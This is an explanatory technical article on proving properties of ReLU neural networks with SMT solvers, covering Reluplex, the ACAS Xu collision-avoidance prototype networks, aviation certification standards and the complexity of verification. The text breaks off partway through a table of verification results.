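# Proving properties of neural networks with SMT solvers for aviation safety, and why a proof does not explain a decision

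## What is being proved, and about what kind of system?

Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically how it behaves on every input in a given range. One way to do this is with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues described an SMT solver designed for neural networks and applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype's networks have been the field's standard test case since then.

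Aircraft software needs approval from a regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its developers have to show that it meets its requirements. That is hard to show for a neural network because its behaviour was learned in training and not written by a programmer. An SMT solver can provide part of the evidence by determining what the network will do across a whole range of situations. It does not explain why the network made a particular decision, which a pilot or an accident investigator is likely to ask.

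### Networks, properties and counterexamples

A feedforward neural network is a function. Numbers enter at one end, pass through a series of layers and come out at the other end, with no loops on the way. Each node in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and adds a constant, the bias. In the hidden layers, those between input and output, the result then goes through a simple nonlinear step. Here that step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the larger of its input and zero. When the input is positive the ReLU is "active" and passes it on unchanged; when the input is negative the ReLU is "inactive" and returns zero. If v is the list of values in one layer, W the table of weights and b the list of biases, the next hidden layer is

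v′ = max(0, Wv + b).

Training adjusts the weights and biases over many passes through a set of examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, and the network is an ordinary but very long formula.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input x, two hidden nodes and one output. One hidden node computes max(0, x) and the other computes max(0, −x). The output is their sum, which is the absolute value of x.

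A property is a statement that every input in a given region yields an output in a given set. For this little network, one such property is that the output is at most 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. The region contains infinitely many values of x, but the proof needs only two cases. If x is zero or more, the output equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the other ReLU is active and the output equals −x, which is also at most 1. A claim that the output stays below 0.9 on the same region would be false, and the input 0.95 would be a counterexample. The properties of interest for ACAS Xu have the same form, for example that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing.

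### What testing leaves open

A test checks one input, and developers of collision avoidance systems run a great many tests. Katz and colleagues mention earlier certification work that used 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) ran 10 million in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. For the wider ACAS X family, *ACAS X*, a project page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, reports billions of virtual flight hours.

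Numbers like these are a good measure of how often something goes wrong, but much weaker evidence that it never does. If a fault shows up in one of every 100 million encounters, a test of ten million random encounters would miss it about nine times in ten. Testing every input is also impossible, because the five 32-bit numbers that an ACAS Xu network takes as input allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, roughly a 1 followed by 48 zeros.

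One way to make testing exhaustive is to round the inputs to a coarse grid before they reach the network, then run the network at every grid point. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) builds on this approach. However, rounding changes the system under study, and there are too many grid points to test unless the network has only a few inputs. A proof about the original network has to cover the inputs between the grid points as well, as the two-line argument above does.

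Simulation is still useful because it can include sensor noise and the movement of both aircraft. It also estimates the collision rate, which a yes-or-no theorem about a network's output does not provide.

### From SAT to SMT

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some assignment of values to its variables. The formula "(a or b) and not a" is satisfiable because it is true when a is false and b is true. Adding "and not b" makes it unsatisfiable. A SAT solver picks a value for a variable, works out the consequences, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction.

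An SMT solver does the same for formulas whose basic statements come from some mathematical theory. The theory that matters here is linear real arithmetic, in which the statements compare sums of variables, each multiplied by a constant, with a fixed number. Take this formula:

(x ≥ 2 or y ≥ 3) and x + y ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

In the usual design, a SAT engine works on the formula's logical structure and treats each inequality as simply true or false. It might begin by choosing x ≥ 2. A second component, the theory solver, then checks whether any real numbers satisfy all the chosen inequalities. None do, because x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 0 make the sum at least 2, which the formula doesn't allow. The SAT engine drops that choice and tries y ≥ 3, which fails in the same way. No choices remain, so the answer is UNSAT (unsatisfiable). If the formula had allowed x + y to reach 5, the answer would have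 been SAT, along with values that anyone can check, such as x = 2 and y = 0.

Trained networks suit SMT solvers fairly well. Their weights are constants, so every weighted sum is linear. A ReLU can be written as an "or": either its input is at least zero and the output equals the input, or its input is at most zero and the output is zero. To test a property, the solver searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in the region whose output falls outside the permitted set. SAT therefore means that the solver has found a counterexample, and UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds.

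### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of an impending collision and recommends a manoeuvre. ACAS X is the family of systems developed to succeed it, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. For horizontal avoidance, ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict (do nothing), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

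The choice depends on seven quantities:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to one's own
- one's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities and costs. Instead of writing rules for choosing an advisory, they computed a score for every advisory in every state of a large grid and stored the scores in a lookup table. In flight, the system finds the grid point nearest to the current situation and chooses the advisory with the best score.

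The table is too large for certified avionics. According to Julian and colleagues, the full version takes hundreds of gigabytes. Reducing it by a factor of 180 leaves 120 million states with five scores each, which still take over 2 GB, while older certified avionics could comfortably hold less than 120 MB. Certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. Memory has grown since, but not enough. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites 512 MB for the latest variants of one widely known flight management computer.

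Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the table. A single network with about 600,000 weights and biases needed only 2.4 MB, but it took fifty times as long as a table lookup. They got the speed back by splitting the job among 45 small networks and running only one at a time. Each network covers one of five possible previous advisories combined with one of nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation.

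In the version that Katz and colleagues verified, the whole set of networks takes up less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs (the remaining five quantities), six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs (300 in total), and five outputs, one score per advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Julian and colleagues choose the highest score instead, and their small networks are slightly narrower, so figures from the two papers do not always match.

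In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of networks did about as well as the table. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 in 10,000 with the networks and 1.472 in 10,000 with the table, although the networks reversed the direction of a turn somewhat more often. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the table at every grid point. The networks' advice matched the table's on 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it calls for a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 per cent on turns for their earlier single network.

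Some of that gap may come from the tables. The five tables in the 2026 comparison hold nearly 90 million states each, or nearly 450 million in total, while Julian's group worked with 120 million in total, so the networks may well have been trained on a different version.

The 45 networks were research prototypes. The standard for the published system, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), instead specifies an algorithm that relies on optimised lookup tables and gives climb and descend advisories as well as turns. (EUROCAE is the European standards body; its American counterpart, RTCA (2021), numbers the same document DO-386.) Boniol and colleagues likewise describe certified tables as the logic used in operation. A theorem about the networks therefore does not carry over to ACAS Xu equipment built to the standard.

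Researchers are still studying how to compress the tables. Boniol and colleagues shrink them with a data structure that reproduces every advisory exactly. Christensen and colleagues, working on simplified open-source relatives of the system, keep the neural network and add a small table that overrides it at every grid point where it is wrong.

### How airborne software earns approval

Developers of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, which RTCA issued in 2011. It sets objectives for planning, developing and verifying software, and describes the evidence that shows a developer has met them. The FAA advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. How much a developer must do depends on the damage a failure could cause. A safety assessment of the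 aircraft assigns each function a design assurance level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. The previous edition, DO-178B, had 66 objectives at Level A, according to the conference talk *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011).

This scheme already allows mathematical proof. Under DO-178B, proof was an "alternate method", and it was up to the applicant to persuade the authority to accept it. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, sets out how the objectives change when a developer uses formal methods. The FAA also recognises DO-333, but only alongside DO-178C. A proof can therefore replace or strengthen particular pieces of evidence within a much larger body of work.

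Tracing connects that body of work. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that each requirement must lead to the lines of code that implement it, to the tests of that code and to the test results. Tracing in reverse exposes code that serves no requirement. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the line that limits a turn to 3 degrees per second, but one ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and none of them can be traced individually to a requirement. Their values come from the training data, so Durand and colleagues argue that tracing would have to extend to the data as well. The intermediate layers don't help, because the quantities computed there need not correspond to anything an engineer would name.

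ACAS Xu is one of the easier cases. Its lookup table gives the right answer at every grid point, so there is a full specification to check the network against. A network that finds a runway in a camera image has no comparable specification.

The standards bodies had recognised the mismatch by April 2021, when SAE International published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a review of how and why existing standards fall short for artificial intelligence. A joint committee then began writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. Christensen and colleagues find that developers have shown machine learning to be compatible with the conventional process only up to level C, and only for selected applications.

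No defined standard for neural networks is called "FAA-grade", though people sometimes use the phrase loosely for solver-based verification. A developer who proves a property of a network can present the proof to the FAA as a piece of evidence, but the agency's research and policy on such evidence are still developing.

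## How does a question about a neural network become a question for a solver?

To check a neural network with an SMT solver, a developer has to combine the network, the input region and the property in one formula, so that any values that satisfy the formula are a counterexample to the property. Katz and colleagues did this for ACAS Xu. The steps are the same for their small network with two hidden nodes, whose output y is the absolute value of its input x.

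### Writing the formula

Suppose that y must stay below 0.5 whenever x lies between −0.4 and 0.4. The solver searches for a counterexample, so we ask it whether y can reach 0.5 for some x in [−0.4, 0.4].

The formula needs a variable for each number that the network computes. A hidden node gets two variables, one for the weighted sum before the ReLU and one for the result after it. With s₁ and s₂ for the sums and r₁ and r₂ for the results, the whole question looks like this:

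| Constraint | Role |
|---|---|
| −0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.4 | the input region |
| s₁ = x and s₂ = −x | the weighted sums in the hidden layer |
| r₁ = max(0, s₁) and r₂ = max(0, s₂) | the two ReLUs |
| y = r₁ + r₂ | the output |
| y ≥ 0.5 | the opposite of what the property requires |

The solver looks for values that satisfy all of these constraints at once. If it proves that none exist, it returns UNSAT, and the property holds. If it finds some, it returns SAT with a value for every variable. If the region were [−0.6, 0.6], for example, the solver could return x = 0.55, s₁ = 0.55, s₂ = −0.55, r₁ = 0.55, r₂ = 0 and y = 0.55. Anyone can check that answer by running the network on 0.55.

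The solver's query negates the output condition but keeps the input region unchanged. A mistake in the region can make the result meaningless. If someone typed 0.4 ≤ x ≤ −0.4, no x would qualify, and the solver would correctly answer UNSAT for any network.

Every constraint in the table is linear except the two ReLUs. The separate before and after variables keep the nonlinear part confined to one relation between s₁ and r₁ and another between s₂ and r₂. In plain linear arithmetic, each relation becomes an "or":

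(s₁ ≥ 0 and r₁ = s₁) or (s₁ ≤ 0 and r₁ = 0).

Kuper, Katz and colleagues explain in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) that these "or"s soon overwhelm a general-purpose SMT solver. Reluplex instead accepts "r₁ is the ReLU of s₁" as a basic statement and can delay splitting it into cases until necessary.

Another common encoding replaces the "or" with a variable z₁ that must be 0 or 1. In this encoding, s₁ equals r₁ − t₁, where neither r₁ nor t₁ may be negative, r₁ ≤ 0.4(1 − z₁) and t₁ ≤ 0.4z₁. If z₁ is 0, t₁ must be 0 and the ReLU is active. If z₁ is 1, r₁ must be 0 and the ReLU is inactive. This produces a mixed-integer linear program, which industrial optimisation software can handle. The encoding only works if the developer knows limits on s₁ in advance (here −0.4 and 0.4).

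The formula for one ACAS Xu network has 610 variables: five inputs, 300 sums, 300 ReLU results and five outputs. 305 linear equations and 300 ReLU relations connect them. The formula is small by the standards of SMT solving, and its difficulty does not come from its length.

The same approach works for any nonlinear step made of straight pieces. For example, the larger of two numbers a and b equals b + max(0, a − b). A smooth curve such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, has no exact encoding of this kind. Kuper and colleagues report that attempts to verify sigmoid networks had scaled far less well.

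### Three kinds of property

**Input-output rules** state what the network must or must not do in a region that an engineer has chosen. For the ACAS Xu rule against advising "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and closing, a violation is an input in that region that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest, and so the winning, score:

y_clear ≤ y_weak left and y_clear ≤ y_weak right and y_clear ≤ y_strong left and y_clear ≤ y_strong right.

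Using ≤ rather than < counts a tie as a violation, which errs on the side of caution.

When a rule demands a particular advisory, the inequalities that describe a violation are joined by "or". For example, the network violates the rule "if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise strong right" if any of the other four scores is as low as the score for "strong right". The developer can give the solver these four inequalities as separate questions, and the rule holds only if the answer to all four is UNSAT.

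**Local robustness** is useful when nobody has written a rule. It requires that small changes to a given input x₀ leave the decision unchanged. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a network N δ-locally-robust at x₀ if

for every x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, then N(x) = N(x₀).

Here N(x) is the decision and ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance between the inputs x and x₀. If distance means the largest change in any single input value, the region is a box, and two inequalities per value describe it. Straight-line distance involves squares, which linear arithmetic cannot express. A violation is a point in the box where the decision differs from N(x₀).

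The definition covers one point at a time and doesn't require the decision at x₀ to be right. Somebody also has to choose δ for each point, because a network should tolerate large changes far from the boundary between two advisories, but near it even a tiny change may legitimately change the decision.

Katz and colleagues therefore prefer a version that compares scores instead of decisions. It requires every score to stay within ε of its value at x₀ for all inputs within distance δ of x₀. They tested this property on one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points, with δ fixed at 0.018. It held at three of the points with ε = 0.01, at four with ε = 0.02 and at all five with ε = 0.03. With ε = 0.03, four of the proofs took less than 16 minutes each on a single machine, and the fifth took more than ten hours.

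The question about the small network is a robustness question of this kind. The output is 0 at x₀ = 0, so asking whether y can reach 0.5 on [−0.4, 0.4] is the same as asking whether the score can change by 0.5 when the input changes by at most 0.4.

**Global robustness** drops the fixed point x₀. It requires that any two inputs in a region D that lie within δ of each other get scores less than ε apart:

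for every x and x′ in D: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ, then |y − y′| < ε for every score y.

Both inputs are now unknown, so the formula has to contain the network twice, once with the variables x, s₁, s₂, r₁, r₂ and y, and once with x′, s₁′, s₂′, r₁′, r₂′ and y′. The weights are the same in both copies. For the small network with D = [−1, 1], δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the remaining constraints are

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x′ ≤ 1 and −0.1 ≤ x − x′ ≤ 0.1 and (y − y′ ≥ 0.2 or y′ − y ≥ 0.2).

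No values satisfy this formula, because the absolute value of a number never changes by more than the number itself does.

A single global robustness query covers infinitely many pairs of inputs but is much harder to answer than a local one. It has twice as many ReLUs, and the input region is usually large, so fewer of them are always active or always inactive across it. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could check local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

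### Why the cases multiply

Fixing the state of every ReLU would reduce each "or" to one of its two cases, leaving only linear constraints. Deciding whether linear constraints have a solution is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently even with many variables.

The number of ways to fix the states grows too quickly to check them all. The small network has two ReLUs, so it has four combinations of active and inactive states. Each additional ReLU doubles the count, so n ReLUs give 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own linear program. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

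Many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs cannot occur, or occur for very few inputs. In the small network, the two ReLUs can be both active or both inactive only at x = 0, where both sums are zero. That leaves two cases, negative x and positive x, and the network is linear in each.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of such linear regions grows no faster than n^(hd) for a network with d inputs, h hidden layers and at most n nodes in each layer. For ACAS Xu this comes to 50³⁰, or roughly 10⁵¹, leaving aside a constant factor. This is far below 10⁹⁰ but still too many to enumerate, so a practical solver has to rule out large groups of cases without checking each one.

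### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues argued in the Reluplex paper that a cleverer method is unlikely to avoid the explosion altogether, because it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs.

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

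For the first half of the proof, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, since running the network on it is quick. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that the inputs are real numbers, and the argument did not rule out that every counterexample needs an enormous number of digits. They instead used a list of which ReLUs are active as the certificate, which reduces the problem to a linear program. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one of manageable length, so if there is a counterexample, there is a short one.

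The second half shows that a fast verifier could solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The proof turns any such formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x. For a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

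y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

A single ReLU is enough to compute the "or" of three literals. If all three are false, the sum is 0 and y = 1 − 1 = 0. If exactly one is true, the sum is 1 and y = 1 − 0 = 1. If two or three are true, the expression inside the ReLU is negative, so the ReLU returns 0 and y is still 1.

The network then adds up the outputs of all m clauses, and the output constraint requires the total to be m. For the formula "(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c)", setting a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0 makes the first clause output 1 and the second output 0, so the total is 1 instead of the required 2. Changing c to 1 makes both clauses output 1, which brings the total to 2.

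This works only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, but a network's inputs can take any value in between. If every input is ½, every literal is also ½, so the three literals in each clause sum to 1.5 and every clause outputs 1. The network would then "satisfy" any formula, even a contradictory one.

Katz and colleagues added a small piece of network that was meant to keep each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that it fails, because it lets through every value from 0 to 1. Their replacement computes

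max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

and requires the result to be zero. This is the absolute-value network again, moved sideways and down: it computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. With that repair the proof goes through. A formula with k variables and m clauses becomes a network with about 2k + m ReLUs, so a polynomial-time verifier would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so the difficulty does not depend on having many layers.

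*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hard cases do not depend on weights tuned to exact values such as ½, which training would never produce. If random noise is added to every weight and bias, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network, provided that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently. The proof starts from 3-SAT formulas that either can be satisfied completely or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. The largest possible output of the matching network is (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number that any assignment leaves false. The gap between the two kinds of formula therefore grows with m, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is very unlikely to close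 it.

These are all worst-case results. If P and NP differ, some networks are hard for any verifier, but the results don't show that the networks engineers train are among them, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that they are.

It matters for certification that a counterexample is a short proof that a property is violated, but NP-completeness does not guarantee a short proof that no counterexample exists when the property holds.

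### What changed in October 2026

NP-completeness does not establish how slow the best algorithm must be. To estimate that, researchers use a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case.

The exponential time hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation in late October 2026, and Anthropic followed with *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found without human input. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, gives OpenAI's running time as 2 raised to a constant times n log log n / √(log n),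 apart from a polynomial factor. That exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which the hypothesis said was impossible, but the running time is still far from polynomial. P versus NP was therefore still open as of Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (4 November 2026), and network verification is still NP-complete.

Some finer results about verification now need new proofs. Froese and colleagues had shown, assuming ETH, that going through the linear regions one by one is essentially the best possible method. For a fixed number of layers, the exponent in the running time would have to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. That conclusion may still be true, as Fortnow notes of such results in general. Their other hardness results do not assume ETH. One of them makes it unlikely that any algorithm can keep the number of inputs out of the exponent on n altogether,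 even for networks with a single hidden layer.

The new 3-SAT algorithm does not make network verification faster. The NP-completeness proof turns 3-SAT formulas into networks, so a faster verifier could speed up 3-SAT, but the proof does not give the reverse. A translation from networks to 3-SAT exists, but it would have to express the network's arithmetic in true-or-false variables. For an ACAS Xu network, with about 13,000 weights of many binary digits each, that could easily take millions of variables. With n variables and n in the millions, an algorithm that improves on 2ⁿ can still be far slower than trying all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU states. Fortnow says the result brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem for the same reason, because translating it to 3-SAT adds too many variables.

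Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the original paper's parameters that the algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Practical SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which derives a new constraint from each dead end so that the search doesn't repeat the same mistake. Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat these solvers.

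## How does Reluplex search for an answer, and what did it prove about ACAS Xu?

Reluplex delays deciding which ReLUs are active. It looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, then adjusts any that violate a ReLU. It splits the problem into two cases only if repeated adjustments fail to fix the same ReLU. The adjustment step comes from the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, and "Reluplex" is short for "ReLU with simplex".

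### Simplex as a series of repairs

The simplex method first gives each linear constraint its own variable. For example, x + y ≤ 1 becomes the equation b = x + y, with an upper bound of 1 on b. The problem then consists only of equations and of bounds on single variables.

The search starts with every variable set to 0, which satisfies all the equations but usually not all the bounds. The solver then corrects the out-of-bounds variables one at a time while keeping the equations true.

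Each equation has one variable on its left, whose value follows from the variables on its right. The solver can change a right-hand variable directly and then recalculate the left-hand ones. If a left-hand variable is out of bounds, the solver must first swap it with a right-hand variable whose own bounds let it move in the direction needed. This swap, called a pivot, only rewrites the equation. For example, b = x + y becomes x = b − y.

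A repair may push another variable out of bounds, which then needs its own repair. If all the variables end up within their bounds, the answer is SAT. If a left-hand variable is out of bounds and no variable on the right side of its equation can move to bring it back, the answer is UNSAT. Suppose the example also requires x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 0. The solver raises x to 2, which makes b equal to 2, above its upper bound of 1. Lowering b requires lowering x or y, but both are already at their lower bounds, so the constraints have no solution.

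A poor choice of pivots can make the search loop. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs* (Katz, 2018) describes one remedy, Bland's rule, under which the solver always picks the lowest-numbered eligible variable. The rule guarantees that the search ends, but it is slower than some other ways of choosing.

### Letting the ReLUs be wrong for a while

The simplex method cannot express r = max(0, s). Reluplex represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, s and r, and lets them change independently. It first repairs all violated bounds. Then it picks a ReLU that violates r = max(0, s) and either sets r to max(0, s) or sets s to r. If the variable it needs to change is on the left of an equation, it pivots first. If this change violates any bounds, the solver goes back to repairing them.

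Katz and colleagues work through an example on their small network. They ask whether the output y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when the input x lies between 0 and 1. Every equation has an extra variable that measures the gap between its two sides, and both bounds on that variable are 0. An equation that doesn't hold therefore shows up as a variable out of bounds, which the simplex rules can repair. The run goes like this:

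| Step | x | s₁ | r₁ | s₂ | r₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y should equal r₁ + r₂ |
| Raise r₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | r₁ should equal max(0, s₁) |
| Raise s₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s₁ should equal x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s₂ should equal −x |
| Lower s₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

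The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5. Reluplex found it without splitting on either ReLU.

The paper describes the network's output as identical to its input, but its equations give the absolute value of x. This small slip doesn't affect the run, because the two are equal when x is between 0 and 1. The weights in Katz's lecture slides, which go through the same example, also give the absolute value.

### When repairs are not enough

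The earlier question was whether this network's y can reach 0.5 when x lies between −0.4 and 0.4. It can't, but repairs alone would never prove that. Suppose the search has reached x = 0.4, with s₁ and r₁ also at 0.4. For y to be 0.5, r₂ has to be 0.1, but s₂ is −0.4, so r₂ should be 0. Setting s₂ to 0.1 fixes the second ReLU but moves x and s₁ to −0.1, so r₁ should now be 0 instead of 0.4. Since no solution exists, every repair violates another constraint, and the search could go on forever.

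Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches a limit. Katz and colleagues set the limit at five, which had worked well in trials. One branch adds the constraint s ≥ 0, which makes the ReLU active, and the other adds s ≤ 0, which makes it inactive.

Without the split, the bounds don't settle the question. Both s₁ and s₂ lie between −0.4 and 0.4, so r₁ and r₂ lie between 0 and 0.4. Their sum y is therefore at most 0.8, which is more than 0.5. This estimate is too high because it allows for r₁ and r₂ both being 0.4, which would require x to be 0.4 and −0.4 at the same time.

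Now split on the first ReLU:

- **Active:** s₁ is at least 0, so x lies between 0 and 0.4. Then s₂ is at most 0, r₂ is 0, and y equals r₁, which is at most 0.4.
- **Inactive:** s₁ is at most 0, so r₁ is 0 and x lies between −0.4 and 0. Then s₂ is at most 0.4, and y equals r₂, which is also at most 0.4.

y cannot reach 0.5 in either branch, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds. One split was enough for two ReLUs because the state of the first determined the state of the second.

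Splitting also guarantees that the search ends. A network has finitely many ReLUs, and once the solver has split on all of them, each branch is an ordinary linear problem. From this, Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex is sound (its answers are correct) and complete (it can always reach one). The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but their program rounds its numbers to save time. In the worst case, the solver must still check all 2ⁿ combinations.

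### Tightening bounds and jumping back

Reluplex keeps recalculating the bounds on its variables during the search. Suppose an equation reads t = 2p − q, with p between 0 and 1 and q between 0.5 and 3. The largest possible t is 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the smallest is 2 × 0 − 3 = −3. If the solver had looser bounds for t, it replaces them, and the new bounds may tighten others. If the bounds show that the sum entering a ReLU is always positive, the ReLU must be active, and if the sum is always negative, the ReLU must be inactive. The solver doesn't need to split on the ReLU in either case.

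A solver can also work out bounds backwards from the output, which would settle the question above without any split. If y is at least 0.5 and r₂ is at most 0.4, then r₁ must be at least 0.1, so the first ReLU is active and x is at least 0.1. The same reasoning with r₁ and r₂ exchanged shows that x is at most −0.1, which is a contradiction.

The ACAS Xu networks are too complicated to solve by tightening bounds alone, but tightening works well combined with splitting. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, tightening fixed the state of all the others. Since recalculating bounds takes time, their program updates one variable's bounds after each pivot and goes through all the equations only once every few thousand pivots.

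A branch has no solution if some variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound. The solver then undoes its most recent split, and it can often undo several at once. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth. Trying the other branches of splits six, seven and eight would lead to the same contradiction, so Reluplex drops all three. SAT solvers use the same technique.

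The paper's appendix describes a further shortcut. If the sum entering a ReLU can be negative only by a tiny amount, the solver can ignore those negative values and treat the ReLU as active. Any counterexample it finds is still valid, but an UNSAT answer no longer proves the property, because a counterexample could involve the negative values the solver ignored.

### Reluplex against the solvers of 2017

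Katz and colleagues built their prototype on GLPK, an open-source linear programming package. They compared the prototype with four general-purpose SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSAT) and with Gurobi, an optimisation program. Each solver had four hours for each of eight simple queries on two arbitrarily chosen ACAS Xu networks. For each query, the solver had to determine whether one of the network's outputs could reach a certain value.

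| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| CVC4 | 0 | |
| Z3 | 0 | |

According to Katz and colleagues, the SMT solvers did poorly because they use exact arithmetic and don't support ReLUs directly. Judging by its logs, Gurobi was quick whenever it could answer without splitting into cases, and timed out whenever it had to split.

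The comparison has two weaknesses. The answer to all eight queries was SAT, so it tested how fast the solvers find an example, not how fast they prove that none exists. The encoding also probably put Gurobi at a disadvantage. It represented each ReLU as a choice between 0 and 1, with a "very large" constant in place of actual limits on the sums. Gurobi starts by allowing fractions between 0 and 1, and with such a large constant, even a tiny fraction lets s and r take almost any values. Tighter limits would have ruled out more of those values.

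Even so, Reluplex handled much larger networks than earlier dedicated tools, which had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 nodes.

### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

The main experiment checked ten properties that express three general expectations: the networks should not order unnecessary turns, their advice should be consistent within a region, and they should not order strong turns when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time. Properties 1 to 4 apply to most or all of the 45 networks, and the other six apply to one network each.

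| | Property | Networks | Result | Seconds | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | In the same region, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 463 (proof), 82,419 (violations) | 88,388 (proof), 284,515 (violations) |
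| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 28,156 | 52,080 |
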